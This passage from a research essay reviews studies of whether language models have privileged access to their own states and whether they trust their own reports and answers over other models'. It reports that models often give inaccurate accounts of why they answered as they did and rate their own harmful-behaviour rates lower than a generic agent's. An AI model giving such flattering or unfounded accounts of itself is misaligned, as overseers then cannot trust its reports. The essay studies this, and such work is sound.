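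These doubts are weak evidence that the models have examined their own introspection and found it unreliable. Anthropic thinks the warnings about training probably do not come from advanced self-awareness and may reflect discussions in the training data of how training could invalidate a model's self-reports, though it considers the concern valid. Anthropic also interviewed versions of Opus 5 from different points in training. Most of the model's views settled early in post-training, while the version with only pretraining gave much more varied and sometimes incoherent answers. This fits Šekrst's finding that a model's way of talking about itself takes shape after pretraining. But it doesn't show that anyone deliberately taught the model these doubts, and Anthropic reports that many of its welfare evaluations concern views it does not train directly.

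The questions that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 include whether the model trusts its statements about its own opinions, identity and experiences, but not whether it trusts them more or less than the statements of another model or a person. That comparison is the important one for the introspection illusion. Anthropic itself compares the claims that different Claude models make, but this doesn't involve one model rating another's reports.

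One incident in the Opus 5 assessment comes closer. In the automated interviews, the model's average estimate of the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right, was 41%. In three longer interviews, where Anthropic also gave the model internal documents and technical papers, its estimates were between 15% and 35%. Anthropic suggests that the model may have anchored on answers it had read in the system card of an earlier model, Mythos 5, whose average estimate was 24%. If so, Opus 5 moved its report about itself towards another model's report, which would be surprising if it gave other models' introspections little weight. But there were only three longer interviews, and the other documents could have caused the change.

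If disclaimers lower a judge's trust in its own reports but not in other models' reports, the excess will be negative. This should happen if the judge has learned "my introspection is unreliable." If it has instead learned "AI systems can't introspect reliably," it should mark down every model's reports equally, and the reversal would appear only in comparison with human reports. Kim and colleagues, whose work Šekrst describes, found that safety training made models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves and also to animals and natural objects, which gives some reason to expect the doubt to extend to other models.

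The disclaimers may also have little effect on how a model rates specific reports. People admit to bias more readily in general than in a judgement they have just made, and a model could likewise call its introspection unreliable and then give a particular report a 90% chance of being correct. Most of the interview questions also concern the model's experiences, values and treatment, so a model that has learned to express doubt about its feelings may not express the same doubt when it reports that a hint did not change its answer.

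We can check this cause by removing from the prompt the usual chat format, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is. Šekrst found that without these markers, most of the trained self-description did not appear and the models went back to behaving much as they did after pretraining. A negative excess that comes from trained disclaimers should therefore shrink without the markers, while one that comes from imitating human writers should survive.

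### Self-descriptions that fit any model

A model's account of itself may contain nothing specific to that model. The model may explain its answers by applying a general theory of how AI assistants work, which is roughly what Blandfort and Pawar conclude. If so, it can apply the same theory when judging any report, and "I compared the options and chose the one with the best support" will seem equally plausible whichever model wrote it. The model should then trust its own reports no more than other models' reports, and changing the label on a report should make no difference.

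A philosophical argument in *Missing the Subject* (Zakharova, 2025) leads to the same prediction. Zakharova discusses an experiment in which Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model judged whether the setting was high or low from the style of what it had just written. Zakharova compares this to asking a person to write a paragraph about elephants and then infer from it whether she had been anxious or confident. Anyone else could infer the same thing by reading the paragraph. If self-reports generally rest on text that others can read, a model has no more reason to trust its own than another model's.

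Even generic descriptions could make a model appear to trust its own self-reports more than those of a model from another developer. If one company's models usually express doubt about themselves and another's do not, each model may find the familiar style more convincing. This would resemble naive realism in people. The effect should be small between models from the same company. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 made the same substantive points across the interview questions, so either model should find the other's account familiar.

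### What counts as a model's own report

A person's body, memories and name normally belong together, so people rarely doubt which reports are hers. A model's "own" reports could be those of the weights, the running conversation or the named character, and it is unclear whether reports from another copy of the same model count.

The weights are the most stable of these, but models with the same weights can have different names. Anthropic released the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. If Mythos 5.1 judges a report by Fable 5.1, the report came from the same weights but carries another model's name. A preference for its own name would not lead Mythos 5.1 to favour that report. Imitation would not either, unless the prompt told the judge that "you" wrote it. Shared weights matter mainly because they make the two models likely to compute the same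 things when they read the same text.

Direct access is limited to the current conversation, and even there a model has less continuity than a person. Zakharova, following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that different data centres may handle different steps. The main link between steps is the written record of the conversation, which the system rereads each time. If "own" means "from this conversation", a report from last week's conversation is no more the model's own than a stranger's, and the prediction from directness applies only within a single conversation.

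The named character is the assistant that the developer has trained the model to present, such as Claude. A model's preference for its own name depends on this character, and trained disclaimers probably do too, because they are part of how the assistant speaks. An experimenter can change the character without changing the weights by instructing the model to answer as someone else. The causes that depend on the character should then weaken or move to the new name. Anthropic's assessment uses more than one meaning. It focuses on the Claude character, treats individual instances as the candidates for moral concern, and assumes that instances share traits such as preferences.

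Another copy of the model has the same weights and usually the same name, but it is running a different conversation. Its report reaches the judge as text, so directness predicts no excess trust in it. If the judge also receives the copy's whole conversation, it can recompute the copy's activations, and the copy's report becomes as direct as one of its own. The nearest human case may be someone who resembles us closely. Pronin describes a brain-imaging study in which people judging others' mental states showed the activity typical of thinking about themselves, but only when they saw the others as similar. A judge that estimates what it would have done in the copy's place should often be right, so it may have good reason to trust its own assessment of the copy's report. Imitation gives no clear prediction for a label such as "another copy of you", because human writers have rarely needed one.

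The label "you wrote this" can suggest all these meanings at once, so an experiment that uses only this label could find an excess without showing which kind of ownership produced it.

### Whether the comparison requires experience

A model does not need to feel anything to overrate its own reports, just as a credit-scoring formula does not need to feel anything to favour applicants from one district. This answers the possible objection that Pronin's illusion cannot occur in a system that feels nothing because the illusion is partly about how thoughts feel.

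The objection has more force against Pronin's explanation, which relies on a feeling to explain why people find their own thoughts convincing. If directness is redefined as access to earlier activations, without that feeling, the explanation no longer gives a reason why access should increase trust. Pronin also suggests that people's reliance on their own introspections may be a by-product of consciousness. If so, a model without consciousness would lack this cause, but it could still show a positive excess because it imitates human writers or prefers its own name. Whether a model shows the excess would therefore be poor evidence of whether it has experiences.

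Zakharova raises a different objection, that a language model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting. On her view, a model's fluent first-person reports are like a convincing diary that a novelist writes for a character who never introspects. She adds that people who introspect normally can't be mistaken about whose state they are noticing. A woman who feels hungry may be wrong about whether it is really hunger, but she can't recognise the hunger and then wonder whether it is hers. When a model infers a high sampling temperature from a piece of text, the inference still leaves open whether the text is its own. Zakharova also objects that if all self-monitoring counts as introspection, the term will cover many systems that clearly do not introspect.

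These arguments may show that "introspection" is the wrong word for what models do, but a model could still overrate its self-reports. Many of the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected probably did not come from introspection either, and people trusted them anyway. If a model could not introspect at all but rated its own reports as though it could, that would be an especially clear case of misplaced trust. Zakharova's point about mistaken identity does affect the prediction, because a judge that can't tell whose text it is reading can favour its own only through the label, a familiar style or activations from the same conversation.

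Šekrst objects that a machine's statement counts as evidence of the state it describes only if the statement is about that machine and depends on that state. After pretraining alone, a model's "I" does not reliably refer to the model, so its reports fail the first condition. After post-training, the reports still changed with the framing of the question and did not depend on the model's state. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to have it. By the same reasoning, a model's frequent warnings about its own introspection may be true, but they can't establish that its introspection is poor. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that a test of introspection should require the model to represent its own task-related states, not merely use them.

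A report can fail all these conditions and still receive a rating that is too high. The objections matter more when choosing which reports to test. Nobody can currently check whether a model's report "I find this conversation pleasant" is true, so nobody can say what rating it deserves. But "The hint did not change my answer" refers to a particular answer, and an experimenter can test it by asking the question again without the hint.

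### The five predictions compared

More than one cause may operate in the same model, and their effects may cancel out. If the word "you" raises a judge's trust by 10 points and trained disclaimers lower it by 10, the average excess will be zero, just as it would be if every self-report were generic. An average over all reports therefore isn't enough to identify the cause. The causes differ more clearly in where the excess should appear and in what makes a report the model's own.

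| Cause | Expected excess | Where it should appear | What makes a report the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Positive or none | Live reports only | The running conversation |
| Imitation of human writing | Positive | Reports that the prompt attributes to "you", truly or falsely | The word "you" |
| Preference for one's own name | Positive | Everything that carries the name, including essays and code | The named character |
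| Trained disclaimers | Negative, or none if the judge doubts all AI reports equally | Mainly reports about inner states, in the usual chat format | The assistant character |
| Generic self-description | None | The same ratings under every label | Nothing, since ownership makes no difference |

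## Whether language models can know their own internal states

The predictions so far assumed that a model's self-reports and other models' self-reports are correct equally often. But a model could be right to trust its own reports more if it knows things about itself that make them unusually accurate. Most research on such self-knowledge compares a model's statements about itself with an outsider's guesses about the same model, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared their participants with observers.

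### Predicting oneself better than an outsider

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly by using facts that an outside observer could also learn. To control for this, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained a target model and a second model on the same examples of the target's behaviour, then asked both to predict the target's behaviour on new prompts. If the target predicts itself better than the second model does, it is probably using information that the examples did not supply.

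The predictions concern short answers that are easy to check. The researchers might give the target a list of countries, "Laos, Peru, Fiji", ask for the next one, and record its answer, "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask what the second letter of its response to that prompt would be, and the correct prediction is "o". They ask for a property of the answer because a model could produce the full answer by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt. They also ask whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

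Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the target's most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, was trained on the same examples of Llama's behavior but predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Greater ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

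In a second experiment, the researchers further trained the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. This training included no questions about the new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a stored description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

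Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out, within a single step of processing, the answer it would give and then a property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They could not beat the simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would be swayed, for example by a user who asks "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Predicting this is closer to the self-reports that matter here, such as "the hint did not change my answer", than predicting the second letter of a country is.

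### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model could predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because it resembles itself more closely. Llama and GPT-4o may generalize differently from the same 30,000 examples, and Llama's generalizations may fit Llama better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that the comparison model should be nearly identical to the target.

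"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models, without any extra training, on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. It measured a model's preference within each pair in two ways. The direct measure was log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence), where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. The other measure came from asking the model which sentence was better or acceptable and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies.

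They then correlated each model's replies with every model's direct preferences, including its own. A model with privileged access should match its own preferences better than those of a near twin, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers from which training started. Replies matched another model's preferences better when the two models' direct preferences were more similar, but models matched their own preferences no better than this similarity predicted. The correlation between a model's replies and its own preferences never exceeded .25. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences with no correct continuation.

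This shows that the outside models in *Looking Inward* were too different from their targets to settle the question. It doesn't refute the paper, whose models also showed little self-knowledge before training. A stronger test would train a model nearly identical to Llama to predict Llama's behavior. If it predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, Llama could still be simulating itself, but it would have no knowledge of itself that the other model lacked.

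The evidence on sampling temperature is clearer. Comşa and Shanahan had treated a model's correct estimate of its own temperature as a modest case of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues tested this, as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) describe in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. The model generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low temperature after a request for a "factual" one. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as accurately.

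### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Instead of looking for a state that already exists, an experimenter can create one and ask about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, with a method called concept injection:

1. The experimenter asks the model to "Tell me about dust" and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves a pattern that represents dust.
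2. In a new conversation, the experimenter explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the network, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, the experimenter adds the pattern to the activations at one layer, or stage of processing, while the model answers. On control trials, nothing is added.
4. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then names the concept correctly in a coherent answer.

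The order in the last step matters because injecting "dust" can make a model start writing about dust. The model could then infer the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these 2025 experiments, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. None of Anthropic's production models reported an injection in 100 control trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model said it detected nothing, yet added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

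Lindsey ruled out the possibility that the patterns made the model more likely to say yes to anything, because they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. Lindsey also ruled out the possibility that the model claimed an injection because this gave it an excuse to mention the concept. In a version of the experiment where the model could name any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

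These rates make a detection much more informative than a denial. If half of all trials contained an injection, a claim to detect one would very probably be right, but after a denial the chance that there had been one could still be as high as 44%. A model that trusted its denials as much as its detections would make the same mistake as Pronin's actors, who trusted a search that found nothing.

The model also needed a prompt that told it what to look for. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept, and its descriptions of how the thought felt may be invented.

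In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when the experimenter also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to say the word. Its report therefore depended partly on earlier activations, which a reader of the conversation couldn't see. Those activations also misled the model into claiming an intention that the experimenter had planted.

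### What the models are detecting

In Lindsey's design, the claims "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates the two claims by adding trials in which the model reads in its prompt that it is obsessed with a concept, but no one alters its activations.

Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. But they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't test Claude because people outside Anthropic have no access to its activations. Claude may still be able to distinguish injections from manipulation through the text, but Lindsey's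 experiment doesn't establish that.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. They gave models a text with ten labelled positions, injected a concept at one position or none, and asked the models to identify the position. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

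| Model | Named the correct position | Named a position when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Random patterns of the same size did not produce this accuracy, and neither did writing the concept's name into the text. The researchers traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. In one test, the researchers set the gate heads to their values from an injection at one position and the router heads to their values from an injection at another. The model usually reported the position used for the router heads. Restoring the gate heads to their normal values suppressed the reports.

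This is good evidence that the injected change itself causes the report. But the published figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The rate of false alarms also varied greatly with how the positions were labeled. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection.

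Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspective access, even if the model detects only an anomaly, as long as the report depends on the change in the right way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a higher standard. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, but nobody would say the rule was monitoring its own thoughts. How far to trust a report depends more on its reliability than on this definition. The obsessive prompts are relevant to reliability because they show that the report "someone altered my activations" can be false whenever a strange prompt could have the same effect.

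Other apparent successes disappeared once researchers removed the clues in the text. Some studies asked models to predict labels that the experimenters computed from the models' activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that simple classifiers could predict these labels about as well from the input words alone. When the labels did not correspond to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

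Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal states. They asked four open models to repeat one fixed sentence up to 50 times and try to raise a score secretly computed from their activations. The effects were small and inconsistent, although an earlier study that let models choose their own words had reported success.

### Models that explain their own computations

In ordinary use, where nobody injects concepts, people more often want to know why a model gave a particular answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer such questions and found that models generally explained their own answers better than other models did.

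In one task, the target, Qwen3-8B, received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In another, the target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict the effect. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

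| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen hints that changed its answer roughly half the time. Its predictions of no change were therefore very weak evidence that its answer would stay the same.

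In a third task, explainers described what kind of input activates a given pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, and this time they included close relatives of that model. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when it explained itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, but 74.1 when the researchers first matched its activations to the target's. Similar activations seem to help explainers, as Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection would suggest. Even the "self-explaining" model was a fine-tuned copy that described the unchanged original. The hint task had no close relative among its explainers, so we can't tell whether a relative would have matched Qwen in that task.

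In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more varied behaviour and found no advantage. They built an automated system that looks for odd responses to realistic prompts and finds their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

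The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change a behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. Each model predicted the other's changes as well as the other predicted its own. Training improved the models' predictions, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation.

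The two studies used almost the same pair of models, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Qwen can work out what it would answer without a hint by answering the question. Predicting whether renaming an input will prevent a mistake may only require understanding how language models generally go wrong. *Looking Inward* fits this explanation, since its models had an advantage in predicting their own short answers but not in predicting whether they would give in to pressure.

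Models can also learn to report preferences that nobody has described to them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The researchers assigned each character random weights for five features, such as noise and price. The model saw only the choices during training, and the researchers later asked it to state the weights in separate conversations.

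The table compares two stages of training for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights.

| Training stage | Choices and intended weights (correlation) | Stated weights and weights behind the choices (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 steps | .92 | .83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could say how it was choosing. In further models built from these two stages, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more when the reports were accurate. This partly addresses the concern that a model only looks up a separate fact about its preferences. But the study did not compare the model with an outsider, who could have estimated the same weights by watching the choices. It therefore shows that a report can share its cause with the behaviour it describes, but does not establish that the model has privileged access.

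### Describing one's own habits

Users often ask a model what it tends to do across many answers. Blandfort and Pawar concluded from their measurements that models' descriptions of these tendencies are mostly generic. They tested twelve model set-ups on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. The models then predicted their own rates, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

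| Information given | Model about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 when the same model was asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured record in other situations | .19 | .28 for an outside analyst with the same record |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 when the same model was asked about AI agents in general |

The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the models' behaviour better than the models themselves did, by about .10 (95% confidence interval .02 to .19). This may be because it was better at reading data than the smaller models. But the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. If they could add private knowledge to the record, they should have done better with their own.

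In the other comparisons, the same model answers both questions, so there is no difference in ability. With the exact test questions, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. The model's predictions about itself correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar resemblance between participants and observers.

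Similar behavior across models could explain this result in some evaluations but not in others. When models answered exam questions, only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model, which left each model little to know about itself in particular. In some tests of whether models followed rules while carrying out tasks, the figure was about 97%, so there was much that models could have known about themselves but mostly did not.

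Models did answer differently about themselves than about a generic AI agent when a high rate meant harmful behaviour, estimating their own rate 15 percentage points lower. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only .02 higher for the more capable models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) than for smaller ones, although the confidence interval (−.12 to .17) does not rule out a larger improvement.

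Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might be able to accurately report their next answer but not their habits. The computation that produces an answer contains that answer, so training can connect a report to it. But no single computation contains the rate at which a model does something across hundreds of situations. The model would have to store that rate as a separate fact, and ordinary training does little to encourage this.

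### Asking about a state can change it

Some welfare assessments ask a model to rate its own sentiment as a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such ratings describe the model's state before the question. They studied happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights, over 100 conversations for each model.

For each state, the researchers built a probe, which scores how closely a model's activations match a known pattern. The pattern for happiness, for example, is the difference between the activations of a model told to act happy and one told to act sad. The probes measured something real. When the researchers pushed activations along these patterns, another model could usually tell which response was meant to show more of the state.

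After each response, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question so it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They compared the rating with the probe's score before the question and at the start of the answer. Where ratings and scores were clearly related, the score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, and the score at the start of the answer explained 13.6%.

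The question itself had changed the state. The probe's score after the question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from its score when the user's normal next message came instead. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the score just as much, so the mention of feelings was not the cause. Any new question becomes part of the text that determines the activations.

The rating question also changed how the conversations ranked. This matters more than a uniform shift, which would still leave happier conversations with higher ratings than sadder ones. Scores at the start of consecutive responses typically correlated at .50, but scores after the rating question correlated at only .12 with scores after the normal next message.

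The earlier activations still exist, and a model could in principle use them when it answers. These models apparently made little use of them, unless they drew on something the probes missed. The ratings also failed to distinguish between states. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Larger models did no better, though the study did not include the largest commercial ones.

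Asking a model to rate a report about its own current state changes the state it might consult. Reports about a settled fact, such as whether a hint changed an earlier answer, are safer because the fact stays the same however the next question affects the model's activations.

### How much extra trust is justified

The evidence for privileged access depends heavily on what the report is about.

| What the report is about | Privileged access | Main evidence |
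|---|---|---|
| The model's short answer to a given prompt | Shown against unrelated models, after training; disputed against near twins | Llama predicted itself 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted it |
| A concept injected into the activations | Shown for some change in the activations; disputed whether models recognise it as an injection | About 20% detection and no false alarms in Claude Opus 4.1; open models confused injections with strange prompts |
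| What caused an answer | Disputed | A 25-point advantage with planted hints, but none with more varied causes |
| The probabilities behind judgements of grammar | Not found without special training | Near twins matched as well as the model itself |
| Sampling temperature | Not found | Another model inferred it equally well from the text |
| General habits | Little or none | Questions about AI agents in general worked as well |
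| Mood-like states, rated as numbers | Weak, and mostly about the state after the question | Ratings barely followed the state before the question |

Even when a model has the clearest advantage over outsiders in predicting itself, it has little reason to trust its own self-reports more than other models' self-reports. In *Looking Inward*, each model predicted itself more accurately than the other predicted it, by 13 points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama, so each had good reason to trust its own predictions about itself over the other's. But GPT-4o had little reason to rate its self-predictions above Llama's, because they were correct 49.4% of the time and Llama's were correct 48.5% of the time, a difference of about 1 point.

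A larger gap in trust can be justified when one model knows itself better than the other knows itself. GPT-3.5 predicted itself correctly only 37.3% of the time, so GPT-4o could reasonably rate its own self-predictions 12 points higher than GPT-3.5's. But any well-informed judge, including GPT-3.5, should rate them 12 points higher too, so this difference does not count towards the own-report excess.

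Privileged access during a live report would not justify a positive own-report excess, because a better-informed model should lower some ratings as well as raise others. If 60% of the model's reports are correct, its ratings and those of a judge without this access should both average 60%, which makes the justified excess about zero.

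## Whether language models favour what they take to be their own

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no study in which language models rated their own reports of internal states against other models' reports. Research on self-reports is mostly about their accuracy, which is a separate question from how much a second model would believe them. The earlier work that Martorell and Bianchi review covers, for example, whether models can identify the questions they can answer, and whether a model's account of its personality matches its behaviour. The discussion of introspection in *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise concerns whether a model has access to its own states that an observer lacks.

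The available evidence is indirect because it concerns answers to factual questions, pieces of text, and names rather than self-reports. If models favour all of these when they take them to be their own, they may well favour their own self-reports too, but that would be a general preference rather than an introspection illusion. The preference could also be weaker for self-reports, or models could trust their own less than other systems', because post-training teaches models to doubt their introspection but does not similarly teach them to doubt their answers on subjects such as geography.

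### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

People tend to grow more confident in a choice once they have made it, which psychologists call a choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, looked for the same bias in language models. They used questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3:

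1. The model answered. The researchers worked out its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b", which they had rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.
2. A follow-up message showed the model its earlier answer or put "xx" in its place.
3. The same message described advice from another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the earlier answer, contradicted it, or was itself replaced by "xx". The adviser did not exist.
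4. The model gave its final answer.

The researchers could record the first answer and still hide it from the model, which nobody can do with a person.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 points. With the answer hidden and no advice, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, so this increase made it overconfident.

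The model might have copied whatever answer was in front of it. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. The model might also have relied more on text in the conversation than on knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so everything the model needed was in the conversation. The bias was about as large as before.

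In another experiment, the follow-up message attributed the visible answer to a different language model of similar size. The table compares how often the model changed the first answer in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, model's own answer | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, model's own answer | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

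Seeing the answer made no significant difference when it supposedly came from another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to be consistent with one's own choices. The pattern resembles differential valuation, since the model gave a visible answer a lot of weight only when it was presented as the model's own.

However, the new prompt attributed the answer to another model and also said that model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer, so the warning may explain some of the difference in results.

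Other results from the same experiments are evidence against a general distrust of other models. When an adviser with a stated accuracy contradicted Gemma, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. With the answer hidden, contradiction shifted Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as the laws of probability warrant, whereas agreement shifted it by roughly the right amount. Gemma usually changed its answer when its initial confidence was below 77%, even if the adviser had 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss.

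Seeing its own answer raised GPT-4o's confidence less than Gemma's, by about 14 points, but GPT-4o overreacted to contradiction even more than Gemma did. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and only 0.7% when they were visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones, so seeing its own answer barely helped it resist a contrary opinion. A model can therefore overrate its own answer when unchallenged and still abandon it when another model disagrees.

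The bias also appears beyond these questions. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted tests of memory and evaluation from human research, ran them on 19 models, and found that models may judge in ways that support their initial choices.

### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) changed the apparent author of an answer without changing the answer. They took four-option exam questions, put the options one at a time in the assistant's reply or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

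They measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how many points higher it was, on average, when the answer appeared as the assistant's.

| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage the model states | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

An answer is equally likely to be correct whether it is presented as the user's or the assistant's, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap. The models also overrated the user's answers. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 135% and 243% for the user's answers, and between 198% and 315% for the assistant's. The direction of the gap is surprising because models often defer to users, which would have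 raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

The models had not chosen most of these answers. A model that took the assistant's words for its own choice might have some reason to be more confident, because answers it had chosen would be correct more often than options an experimenter picked. But the gap also appeared when the models wrote the answers themselves. On maths word problems, their average confidence was 10 to 20 points higher when the answers stayed in the assistant's reply than when they appeared in the user's message.

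The experiment does not isolate the effect of position, because some of the wording also changed. In the version that asked for a percentage, the question used "your answer" when the assistant had given the answer and "the answer" when the user had. The comparison is also with a user, who may be a person, and a judge might treat another model's answers differently.

The result suggests that the bias arises mainly in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model with its version that had only pretraining, and found that post-training was the main cause of poor calibration. On the basic test, in which the model only chose an option, post-training added about 13 points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the chat format added nearly 3 more.

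Debates can also reveal unjustified confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and privately asked each debater after every round how likely it was to win. Only one side can win, so if both give themselves a high chance, at least one is overconfident. The roommates who each claimed the better self-knowledge made the same kind of error. But a debater might be just as confident about any case it had been assigned to read and defend, so the result does not show that it favours a case because it is its own.

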